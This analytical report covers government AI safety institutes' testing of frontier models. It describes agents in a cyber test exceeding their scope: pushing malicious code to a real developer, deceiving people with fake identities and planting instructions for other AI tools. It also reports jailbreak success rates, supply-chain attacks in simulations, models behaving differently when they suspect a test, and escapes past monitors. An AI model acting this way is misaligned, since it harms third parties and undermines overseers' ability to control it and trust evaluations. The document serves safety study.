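UK AISI had experts rate its 47 challenges by the skill they required. A "technical non-expert" was someone like a software engineer with little security knowledge, and an "apprentice" had one to three years in the profession. Few challenges required more than apprentice-level skill, and none required the skills of hackers working for a state.

These percentages are also based on few tasks. The first report included 14 apprentice-level challenges. Sonnet's 36% corresponds to five of them and the older Sonnet's 29% to four, so the improvement between versions is again a single challenge. GPT-4o solved none, which is a more meaningful gap.

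The British testers also looked at how Sonnet failed. They took three challenges it had not solved and gave it help in stages to find where it got stuck. In one, it repeatedly found two of three weaknesses but could not exploit the third, even with hints. In another, it failed although the testers had given it the right strategy and part of the code. In the third, it drew up a correct plan but could not carry it out. This suggests that a novice working with the model would have got stuck in the same places, since the model needed expert help. Three challenges are a small sample, but they are better evidence of the practical danger than the difference between 29% and 36%.

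UK AISI did not describe any such probing of these challenges for o1. It said it had too little time to assess the upper limit of the model's cyber abilities.

### Biology

US AISI took its biology questions from five parts of LAB-Bench, a benchmark of practical research skills. They cover DNA and protein sequences, cloning, laboratory protocols, and the figures and tables in papers. PhD-level experts had answered the same questions. The experts could skip questions while the models had to answer them all, so US AISI gave the experts the score of a random guess for each question they skipped.

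The upgraded Sonnet did clearly worse than the experts on cloning, protocols and figures, about as well on tables, and slightly better on sequences. It beat them on sequences only when it could use Python and standard biology software, which the experts were also allowed to use, so a test without these tools would have understated its ability. Repetition made a similar difference for o1. On the 33 cloning questions, it scored below the experts on single answers but matched them when the testers asked each question 20 times and took the most common answer.

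The multiple-choice format, by contrast, raised the scores. US AISI rewrote 200 of the sequence questions so that models had to supply an answer instead of choosing one, and o1 and most of the other models did worse. Some of their apparent knowledge on the original test was therefore skill at ruling out wrong options. The drop probably overstates the effect, because many of o1's wrong answers were off by one, such as a length of 380 instead of 379.

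These results do not show whether either model could help someone make a weapon. US AISI tested ordinary research skills, not knowledge of biological weapons. It said it remained uncertain what o1's abilities meant for real-world risk, and recommended uplift studies in a laboratory. Government expertise should matter most in assessing this risk, but UK AISI, which had access to more sensitive knowledge of threats, published nothing on biology for either model.

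### Software and AI development

Both institutes tested whether the models could help build AI, because a model that speeds up AI research could also help people develop more dangerous systems. US AISI gave the agents working but mediocre machine-learning programs and asked for better ones. It scored each result from 0%, for matching the original program, to 100%, for matching the best human result on a public leaderboard. Where there was no leaderboard, 100% meant the highest possible score. If the original program classified 60% of images correctly and the best human entry 90%, an agent that reached 75% would score 50%.

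The upgraded Sonnet averaged 57% (standard error 7 points), and the older version averaged 46% (standard error 5 points). US AISI did not consider the difference statistically significant.

The British software score is an equally weighted average of seven types of task. In one of them, Bugged Tools, an agent must work with software tools that may be faulty and notice when they are. o1 succeeded on 24% of its attempts, compared with 72% for the upgraded Sonnet and 73% for o1-preview. That task alone accounts for about seven of the 17 points by which o1 trailed Sonnet. Since the early version of o1 was known to have trouble calling tools, and its predecessor did three times as well, the likeliest explanation is a defect in the unfinished model rather than weak programming ability.

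UK AISI acknowledged that, in the Sonnet test, it had not run some tasks the intended number of times and may have counted some technical failures as failures by the model.

### When the same model gets a different score

Both reports include the upgraded Sonnet, the first as the model under test and the second as a comparison model. Its score on the American machine-learning tasks fell from 57% in the first report to 49% in the second, and the older Sonnet's fell from 46% to 30%. On the British apprentice-level challenges, the upgraded Sonnet's score rose from 36% to 46%.

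Between the two tests, US AISI doubled the number of attempts per task to ten, raised the limit on messages and changed the rules for submitting an answer. It also seems to have dropped one task, on predicting house prices, which is missing from the second set of results. Dropping that task does not explain the fall, because Sonnet's November score would have been 58% without it. The remaining explanations are the changed set-up and chance.

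US AISI and UK AISI warned that their error ranges did not cover changes in the design of the agent. The repeated scores suggest that a few weeks of changes to the testing software could produce a gap of about ten points between two models, and eight of the twelve gaps in the table of main scores are no larger than that. Broad conclusions, such as that neither model was far ahead of those already on sale, are sounder.

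### Safeguards

The institutes tested safeguards only on Sonnet. The early o1, without all its planned protections, was a poor subject for such a test.

US AISI gave the model harmful requests with and without jailbreaks. Most of the jailbreaks were publicly known or close variants of known ones. A grading model then rated the answers from 1, for a refusal or a useless reply, to 5, for expert help. Without a jailbreak, 98% of the answers scored 1. With each of the four jailbreaks in the detailed results, at least half scored 4 or 5. In a trial on 50 answers, the grading model gave the same score as staff on 32 and was within one point on 47, which is accurate enough for a difference this large.

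UK AISI reused a jailbreak it had developed against the older Sonnet. The upgraded model resisted it somewhat better, complying with 78% of the HarmBench requests on a single try, compared with 99% for its predecessor. But it complied with 98% within five tries. When the model worked as an agent, another simple attack raised its compliance with harmful tasks from 13% to 84%. The jailbreaks did not make the model noticeably less capable. It scored 60.6% on a set of difficult science questions without the first jailbreak and 60.1% with it.

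UK AISI concluded that the safeguards would not reliably stop a determined person. Both institutes added that other public models had the same weakness.

This was also the one area where the institutes came close to checking each other's work. Both drew on the same three categories of HarmBench requests, and US AISI tried the same British jailbreak. Although the British testers mainly graded whether the model complied and the Americans graded how useful its answer was, both found that the jailbreak worked.

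### Whether the institutes should have given a verdict

Neither report recommended for or against release, and both warned against taking the results as a sign that a model was safe or fit to launch.

This arguably served the companies better than the public. Anthropic mentioned the joint testing in its launch announcement, and its *Model Card Addendum* presented the testing as part of the company's work with external experts. The results, including the failure of the safeguards, came out four weeks later. OpenAI mentioned the tests of o1 in its system card but left out the results, which were published 13 days after the launch. In the meantime, customers knew that two governments had examined each model and could easily have assumed that the governments were satisfied. The Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* later cited the Sonnet results as evidence of "significant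 shortcomings" in both biology and safeguards.

The institutes had good reasons not to advise for or against release. They had no power over a launch, their tests covered only a few dangers for a short time, and, as AISI had acknowledged, the science was too young to certify a model as safe. That last reason applies more to approving a model than to objecting to one, but the models' abilities gave little cause for objection because they barely exceeded those of models already on sale. The safeguards were weak, but so were those of every other company. Advising against Sonnet's release on that ground would have penalised Anthropic for volunteering its model while competitors with the same flaw released theirs.

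Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports another complaint, that different countries' institutes use different tests, so nobody can use them to declare a model safe or unsafe. OpenAI and Anthropic objected to the lack of common standards between the British and American institutes. The joint reports partly support this objection, since even the two closest partners shared few tasks. But identical tests would not have produced a verdict unless the institutes had also decided beforehand which results would count as too dangerous.

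By October 2024, UK AISI had begun to work on thresholds for how much ability in a model would be too much, and wanted to settle in advance which test results would exceed them. Neither joint report uses such thresholds. The reports only compare each model's scores with those of its predecessors and sometimes those of human experts. For Sonnet, Anthropic itself decided whether the model's abilities called for more protection. It applied its own safety policy and judged that the policy's second level of protection, meant for models with no sign of catastrophic risk, was still sufficient.

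## What British testers found in American models in 2026

The two models in the 2024 joint tests failed most cyber tasks at the level of a junior professional. In April 2026, UK AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

Anthropic was withholding Mythos Preview from general release. Calling a product too dangerous to sell also promotes it, so an outside check was useful. The law firm Stephenson Harwood notes that UK AISI was well placed to provide one because it had early access and had run the same cyber tests since 2023. It could compare Mythos Preview with three years of older models.

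### Mythos Preview and the simulated networks

The expert tasks were capture-the-flag challenges, which each test one skill. To see whether the model could combine skills, UK AISI used a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A full attack takes 32 steps, and the institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview had ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) for each. It took over the whole network in three attempts, which no model had done before, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

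AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack a small, poorly defended company network by itself once somebody had given it access. The simulation had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it remained unknown whether the model could succeed against a well-defended target. Its results were still improving when it reached the token limit, so an attacker who let it use more tokens would probably have done better. It failed on a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the part made up of ordinary computers, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems.

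Within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish one of the institute's simulations. In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, according to Shah's (2026) *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones could be luck, but luck is a less likely explanation for the first success on Cooling Tower. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* identifies Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as the two models that had outpaced the institute's doubling time of about five months for cyber ability.

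Much of an outside tester's value comes from these comparisons. Anthropic could measure its own model but could not easily have shown that a competitor's unreleased model was a few weeks behind. The May result also shows that a finding can quickly go out of date, since two versions with the same name performed differently.

### The early test of Fable 5

In June, UK AISI tested Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic was preparing for general use. It made progress towards a universal jailbreak that Anthropic's other outside testers had not found. Three days after the test, the US government issued an export-control directive, which requires a company to get a licence before giving foreigners a controlled item.

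The finding mattered because safeguards were the main difference between Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5, so a working universal jailbreak would have given any customer something close to Mythos 5. However, the testers had only made progress towards a jailbreak, and government specialists may get further than an ordinary attacker would.

It is also the year's best argument for having more than one team attack a model before launch. A search for jailbreaks has no natural end, and a team that finds none cannot tell whether any exist. A second team with different methods can be useful even if it is no better than the first.

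### Agents that acted against real people

On 21 July, UK AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. Four days later, agents in one of those evaluations began acting against people who were not involved in it.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes the test as routine. To compare a new simulated network with an existing one, staff ran seven models on the two networks, 122 times in all. Each agent worked in an isolated virtual machine and had to break into the simulated network to find a protected piece of data. The testers gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would. They also switched off the cyber classifiers, the developers' filters against misuse. The instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but, as OpenAI noted in its own account, did not explain how the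 agents could use the internet.

The institute found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the 122 runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Anthropic counted nine Mythos 5 runs with such actions, which agrees with the institute's total because the tenth run was by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
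| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Mythos 5 went out of bounds in about one run in five. The other five models never did, but this is weak evidence in their favour because they had only 44 runs between them.

A single agent took most of the 19 actions in one long effort. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reconstructs that effort from the two organisations' later analyses. Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods and failed. It then concluded that the target system obtained software from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and looked for a project there that could give it access. It chose one belonging to a real developer with no connection to the test. The agent created an account, proposed a change that contained malicious code, and emailed the developer to urge approval.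 When an outside programmer warned that the code was malicious, the agent used fake identities to defend it, called the problem an honest mistake, and tried to put the code back. It continued until it ran out of tokens, and the developer never accepted the change.

The same agent sent messages and files to real people and planted instructions meant for other programmers' AI tools. One agent left public notes offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left. The runs were therefore not fully independent, which makes the rate of one in five less precise than it looks.

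XenoSpectrum reports that in six of the eight other Mythos 5 runs, the model repeatedly tried to guess the evaluation computer's password. UK AISI had written in August that no agent attacked its systems or tried to break out of its isolated environment. Both statements can be true if that computer was part of the exercise, which the published accounts leave unclear.

UK AISI discovered the problem on the morning of 28 July, when its security team noticed data leaving through an anonymity network. It stopped all the runs within an hour. By then the behaviour had gone on for up to three days, because the institute had general security monitoring but nothing designed to watch the agents as they worked. It found no evidence of real harm, but acknowledged that several cases came close and that avoiding harm had depended on alert people, such as the reviewer who refused the code and a member of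 the public who opened it only in a protected environment.

### Who was at fault

The British developer and writer Simon Willison (2026) described UK AISI as having "accidentally attacked other companies". Several facts support his placing the responsibility on the tester. UK AISI had chosen to allow open internet access, had turned off the filters, and had not updated its view of the risk as models improved. Some of its instructions also mistakenly prohibited the use of a network that the agent needed for the intended solution, so the agent could not solve the test within the rules. In seven of ten Mythos 5 runs with this fault, the model attacked the forbidden route.

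The faulty instructions do not explain all of the misbehavior, because in some runs an agent misbehaved even though it could have solved the task as intended. Nobody had told any agent to deceive people, and most of the models given the same freedom did not deceive anyone. AISI said this was the first time it had seen deception and autonomy appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

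The tester's nationality had little to do with the incidents. Four others involving Claude models took place in evaluations that a private partner had built for Anthropic. According to Anthropic, the agents in those evaluations were told they had no internet access but reached the internet through a configuration error. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) pointed out that the internet access in the British case was deliberate. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that a second testing organisation disclosed further cases on the same day as UK AISI.

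Such a mistake is more serious when a foreign government makes it. The developer has trusted that government with a more dangerous version of the product than customers get, and an accident can strain its relations with the developer's government as well as with the company. The Record reported that the incidents had raised questions about liability and disclosure rules. If a British agency runs an American model that damages somebody's computer in a third country, it is unclear whom the victim should sue.

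UK AISI published its account on 4 August, a week after the discovery. It informed GitHub and other affected parties, and arranged for METR to review the case independently. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported that UK AISI had scanned about 40,000 older test transcripts for similar behaviour by early August. The law firm Pinsent Masons noted that some commentators suspected the summer's other incidents were a publicity stunt to show off the companies' new models. UK AISI's openness helped to address that doubt, because a government tester has much less to gain from such publicity, especially when it is reporting its own failure.

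### The pause and the new controls

After the incident UK AISI stopped its highest-risk cyber evaluations for about nine weeks. It promised three changes before it would restart them, and on 1 October AISI announced that it had made all three, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre:

- Staff must now justify internet access for a test, and finer controls limit what an agent can reach.
- Monitoring follows each run live and can flag or block actions outside the permitted scope.
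- Test designers assume that a capable model may exceed its instructions, and they check that each task has a solution within the rules.

The institute called this the first phase of the work and resumed most of its testing. The third change is the most important in principle, because the July test relied on the models' own training to keep them away from real people, and such tests are meant to find out what models do when that training fails. The pause also had a drawback, since developers kept releasing models during those nine weeks.

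### GPT-6 Astra in simulation

UK AISI could use simulations to keep studying the July behaviour without the internet. On 28 September, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Such attacks tamper with software the real target is likely to install.

The figures are in a later report by the institute's researchers, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). It describes 100 scenarios, each with a cyber challenge, a permitted target, and a summary of earlier failed attempts. Another AI model simulated the computer systems and the outside world. The researchers recorded how far each tested model went, from looking into a third party to trying to deliver malicious code to it.

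| Model | Developer | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave when it held back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
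| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Some of the scores need to be read alongside the last column. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, mainly because it ran into difficulties, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might have attacked. The rise from GPT-5.5 to Sol to Astra may partly reflect growing skill.

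OpenAI's safety overview for the model, by contrast, concluded that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. The two findings are compatible, because an average over many kinds of task can improve while one kind gets worse. But anyone who read only OpenAI's summary would have missed a more than fourfold rise in one of the most serious kinds of violation. The consultancy Futurum Group adds in *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* that some of this behaviour persisted in a minority of cases when the instructions made the scope explicit. Gooding notes in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that Astra was also the first model to reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability.

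In 89% of its runs, Astra correctly wrote in its reasoning that the replies from its tools were fabricated, so it may have attacked because it believed that no real person was involved. The researchers respond that the attacks were still outside its assigned task. That is true, but disobeying instructions inside a simulation is less serious than knowingly harming a stranger, and the 32% figure does not show which of the two Astra was doing.

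### Why newer Claude models behaved better

On 23 October, UK AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses of the July incident after sharing transcripts and discussing their findings. The British researchers could read the full reasoning of every model they tested, from both companies.

Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the worst case, starting just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code. On a long task, an agent periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary, because the full record would be too long to process. The researchers edited the last summary before the submission and let the model continue with simulated replies. They made up to 16 edits, each adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would be out of scope and harmful, but even after all 16 it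 attacked every time. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 samples.

Its explanations were also poor. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. The researchers identified 15 types of invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated and the attack could go ahead. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had rewarded finishing tasks too strongly. They admit that their evidence for this is indirect, since they do not know how Anthropic trained the model.

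Anthropic's newer models almost never attacked in the 100 scenarios. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic suggests better alignment training may have contributed, while UK AISI cannot rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognized that they were being tested.

The reasons in the table give Anthropic's explanation some support. Mythos 5 mostly stopped when it hit an obstacle, while the newer Claude models mostly wrote that an attack would be wrong or out of scope. But a model that suspected it was being tested could write the same thing. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment evaluation in only 2% of its runs, and the newer models did this much more often, so these results alone cannot show whether they behaved better because they suspected a test.

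The replays are a further reason for caution. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 attacked in 1% of the scenarios or fewer, but when the researchers placed them in the middle of the July incident, both frequently continued the attack, even where they answered separately that it would hurt a real person. This shows that the improvement was fragile, but it does not prove that the models had behaved well only because they were being tested, since a model may find it harder to stop an attack already under way than to avoid starting one. Only Opus 5.5 refrained in both settings, and after reading its reasoning, the researchers thought that awareness of being tested might explain part of the difference.

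Both causes were probably at work. Anthropic knows what it changed in training but has an interest in the more flattering explanation. UK AISI has less at stake but cannot see the training, and it could not tell from the models' behaviour and written reasoning how much of the improvement would persist outside a test.

### A model that expects a test

The problem became more serious with Claude Mythos 5.2. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in the institute's pre-release testing, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This does not mean the model was sure it was being tested, and the suspicion may not change how a model behaves. But outside testers can no longer assume that the model doesn't suspect a test.

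A model that suspects its surroundings are simulated may take more liberties in a test than it would in real use, because it expects nobody to get hurt, while one that suspects its conduct is being checked may take fewer. GPT-6 Astra's results could therefore be worse than its behaviour in real use, and the newer Claude models' results better. Testers cannot apply one standard correction, and a model may have both suspicions in a single run.

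Excluding runs in which the model suspects a test can greatly weaken the evidence. Suppose a tester runs a model 100 times and sees no misconduct. If every run is a fair sample of ordinary behaviour, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate of misconduct is below about 3%. If the model suspects a test in 96 of the runs and the tester has to exclude them, the four remaining runs show with the same confidence only that the rate is below about 53%. Getting back to the 3% bound would take about 2,500 runs at the same rate of suspicion. This is a worst case, because the 96 excluded runs still provide some evidence. The calculation also assumes that the model did not suspect a test in the other four, which its written reasoning cannot guarantee.

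Some kinds of test lose more value than others when a model may be treating its situation as a test. A successful break-in or jailbreak is still real evidence. So is misconduct, which Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat as important evidence even if the model wrote that its surroundings were simulated. The July incident supports their advice, because Mythos 5 had treated real people as part of the exercise. A clean result on an alignment test, which developers would most like to quote at a launch, has lost most of its value.

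If tests before release cannot establish how a model will behave, monitoring it afterwards matters more, but monitoring is also getting harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that in UK AISI's pre-release tests, many of the properties that let people monitor a model were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any reasoning for a monitor to read, solved mathematics problems in these tests that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed only six-minute problems.

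In another test, the researchers had models try to escape from a simulated closed environment while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest environment, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in another 64% of runs, which the 45% figure excludes, so it escaped undetected in about one run in six overall. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps. The tested version of Mythos 5.2 had its safeguards off.

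When a model suspects it is being tested, testers can make the tests more realistic. UK AISI is working on this, but the July incident limits how realistic the tests can be. The open internet connection that made that test convincing also made it dangerous. Limiting an agent to a few approved sites is safer, but it gives the agent another clue that it is being tested.

The other response is to give outside testers deeper access. Apollo Research (2026), a private evaluator, argues that they need to work with a model's internals to detect unspoken suspicion and to alter the model during a test. A tester could then suppress the model's internal signs of suspicion and see whether its behaviour gets worse. Apollo Research says such work had been done on Mythos Preview. This kind of test would be directly relevant to the disagreement about the newer Claude models.

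Anthropic already has tools to detect when a model's awareness of being tested affects its choices. It found this in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, up from 32% for Opus 5. But Cheema says the company gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the models behave better or worse, or by how much. If UK AISI's own tests found no misbehaviour, it would need that estimate from Anthropic to interpret the result, or enough access to the model's internals to make one itself.

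## How Washington cut and restored foreign testers' access in 2026

In 2026 the US government twice interrupted UK AISI's access to American models. In June the Commerce Department used export-control law to stop every foreigner from using two of Anthropic's models. In September, according to unnamed officials, the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. Both restrictions ended within weeks.

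### The directive of 12 June

Trump's executive order of 2 June, which set up voluntary early testing by the US government, explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing, as Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) points out. Axios' *Scoop* attributes that clause to David Sacks, a White House adviser who thought a licensing system would end up benefiting the largest AI companies.

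Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June. On 12 June it received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, that required a licence before any foreign person could have access to either model. The requirement applied to people and organisations abroad, foreign nationals in the United States, and Anthropic's foreign employees. Critics said this amounted to the licensing that the June order had ruled out ten days earlier.

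Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Fable 5 stopped answering at 9:59 pm, less than five hours after the letter arrived, according to a script Willison ran.

### What set it off

The letter did not explain the government's concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Officials told the company that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. As Anthropic understood it, the method was asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The company said this had exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models, such as GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak.

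UK AISI was initially suspected of prompting the department's action, because its red-team lead had announced on 9 June that the institute was making progress towards a universal jailbreak. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) raised that possibility but relayed a Wall Street Journal report that pointed to Amazon. Amazon's researchers had reportedly used Fable 5 to get information that could help in cyberattacks, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, had called the treasury secretary about it. An unnamed official also told Axios that the department acted on a report from another company.

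The evidence suggests that Amazon's finding caused the ban, rather than UK AISI's. The technique Anthropic described does not resemble the British one, which drew harmful answers from the model and later got it to take a series of malicious steps. If the British finding had caused the ban, UK AISI would have lost access to the model because its testing succeeded. Whichever finding was responsible, developers may now worry that any jailbreak report that reaches Washington could take a product off the market, which gives them a reason to invite fewer testers.

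Accounts also differ on whether Anthropic had a chance to avoid the order. Sacks said publicly that the White House had asked the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix Fable 5 or withdraw it, and that Amodei declined. The official who spoke to Axios said an attempt to get Anthropic to pause the release had failed. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, cites a Politico report in which another unnamed official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". In its statement, Anthropic does not mention any such request and calls the affair a misunderstanding.

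Some observers thought the administration was punishing Anthropic. Kahn (2026) recounts an earlier quarrel between the two in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. Anthropic had refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose. Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using the models, and the Pentagon had then labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Dean Ball, a former member of the administration, said he could not tell whether the directive was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security.

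The government's treatment of OpenAI suggests that caution was at least part of its motive. Two weeks after the letter, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. Of the two companies, only Anthropic received a legal order, but if the officials are right, it was also the only one that had turned down a request.

The official who spoke to Axios also said the model had to stay locked down until the US government's own national-security systems were better protected, which might take a few weeks. This reason had little to do with jailbreaks and would apply to any model with strong hacking skills, however good its safeguards. Unnamed officials gave it again in September.

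### Whether remote use is an export

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. It was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can use to tell a single company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence for a particular transaction. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by an American law firm, the letter relied on two provisions:

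- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries of concern, including China and Russia.

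The second provision fits the order poorly, because the order applied to every foreign person. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking capabilities gave the government factual grounds to worry about foreign military intelligence, but the firm calls a worldwide licence requirement on that basis unprecedented.

It was also unclear what Anthropic would be exporting. American law counts some disclosures inside the country as exports. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign engineer in California, for example, the regulations treat this as a "deemed export" to the engineer's home country. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, argues that using a model over the internet does not meet this definition, because the user gets answers but never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code.

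BIS had taken a similar view of other software. In 2016 it said that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls, provided that no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was also considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give BIS authority over remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that legislators did not think BIS already had that authority.

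The government had two possible replies. One was that access allows distillation, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and uses the answers to train another model. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model's ability, access starts to look like a transfer of the technology. The Harvard essay counters that a skilled engineer can slowly work back from an ordinary finished program to its source code, yet the regulations do not treat giving that program to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

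The other possible reply, raised by law professor Alan Rozenshtein, is that an individual answer could be controlled technology, for instance if it contained information needed to build a controlled item. But the letter named the two models and did not identify any such items. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Rozenshtein called the government's legal authority plausible and the facts murky, a reading more favourable to the government than Mayer Brown's or the Harvard essay's.

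Whether export controls cover a foreign tester's work depends on the form of access. Handing over a model's weights would probably count as an export under any of these readings of the law. UK AISI usually tests models over an API, where the legal case for control is weakest. That weaker case did not help the institute in June, because only Anthropic could restore its access, and the company faced penalties if it misjudged the law.

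One Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, challenged the order in the federal court in Washington on 23 June. The Californian company makes software for lawyers and employed developers in Canada who had lost access to Fable 5. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports its claim that the directive went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, and TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* adds its argument that no existing control category covers access to models hosted in the cloud. Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Legion's own lawyers. The suit therefore left open whether the directive was lawful, and its outcome would not stop the department from sending another such letter.

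### What Britain lost and what it asked for

The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that UK AISI lost access while it was evaluating the models. The article gives no source, but the claim is almost certainly right, because the licence requirement covered foreign persons regardless of country or purpose, and Anthropic had switched the models off for everyone. An institute that accesses models through the company's computers has no copy of its own to continue testing.

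The institute and the US government had both tested Fable 5 before launch, so the institute mainly lost the chance to continue testing. It could not develop its partial jailbreak further or check whether Anthropic had fixed the weakness. It had regained access to Mythos 5 by 25 July, when agents in one of its tests began acting against outsiders.

Britain sought an exemption, according to several newspapers. The New York Post, in a story reposted by Awesome Capital as *Trump officials won't let G7 access Anthropic's most advanced AI models* (2026), reported that Keir Starmer, then prime minister, had asked for one for British nationals and companies. An unnamed administration official told the paper that exempting any country, even a G7 ally, would be "completely illogical". The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* cites a source close to Trump who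 told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of an exemption. The Post did not report whether Starmer made a separate case for UK AISI.

If the danger was that hostile users could get around the safeguards, the refusal made some sense for a whole country, because they could do so from a British address as easily as from any other. It made much less sense for UK AISI, a single known organisation that had already tested Fable 5 with Anthropic's agreement.

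On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, as well as the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), all the partners were American. The British government's testers therefore could not use Mythos 5, although a British citizen working for one of the partners could.

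Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic began working with the government to extend access to Mythos 5 to more organisations, including some abroad. The rollback was global rather than special treatment for Britain, as City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* had reported officials would prefer.

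It is less clear what persuaded the department. A summary in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* credits tighter safeguards and an offer by Anthropic to expand the US government's early access. SC Magazine UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders* says that Anthropic introduced a system for verifying nationality, but such a check would have had little purpose once people of any nationality could use Fable 5. If the offer did help, the US government ended the dispute with more early access to Anthropic's next models.

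### Mythos 5.1

On 1 September Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public and Mythos 5.1 to approved organisations. The Financial Times then reported that the company had not given UK AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before release, though it had given access to comparable American organisations. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the FT said this was the first time the institute had missed a major model before launch. Politico's 2024 report about Claude 3 contradicts this, but the decision was still a break with recent practice.

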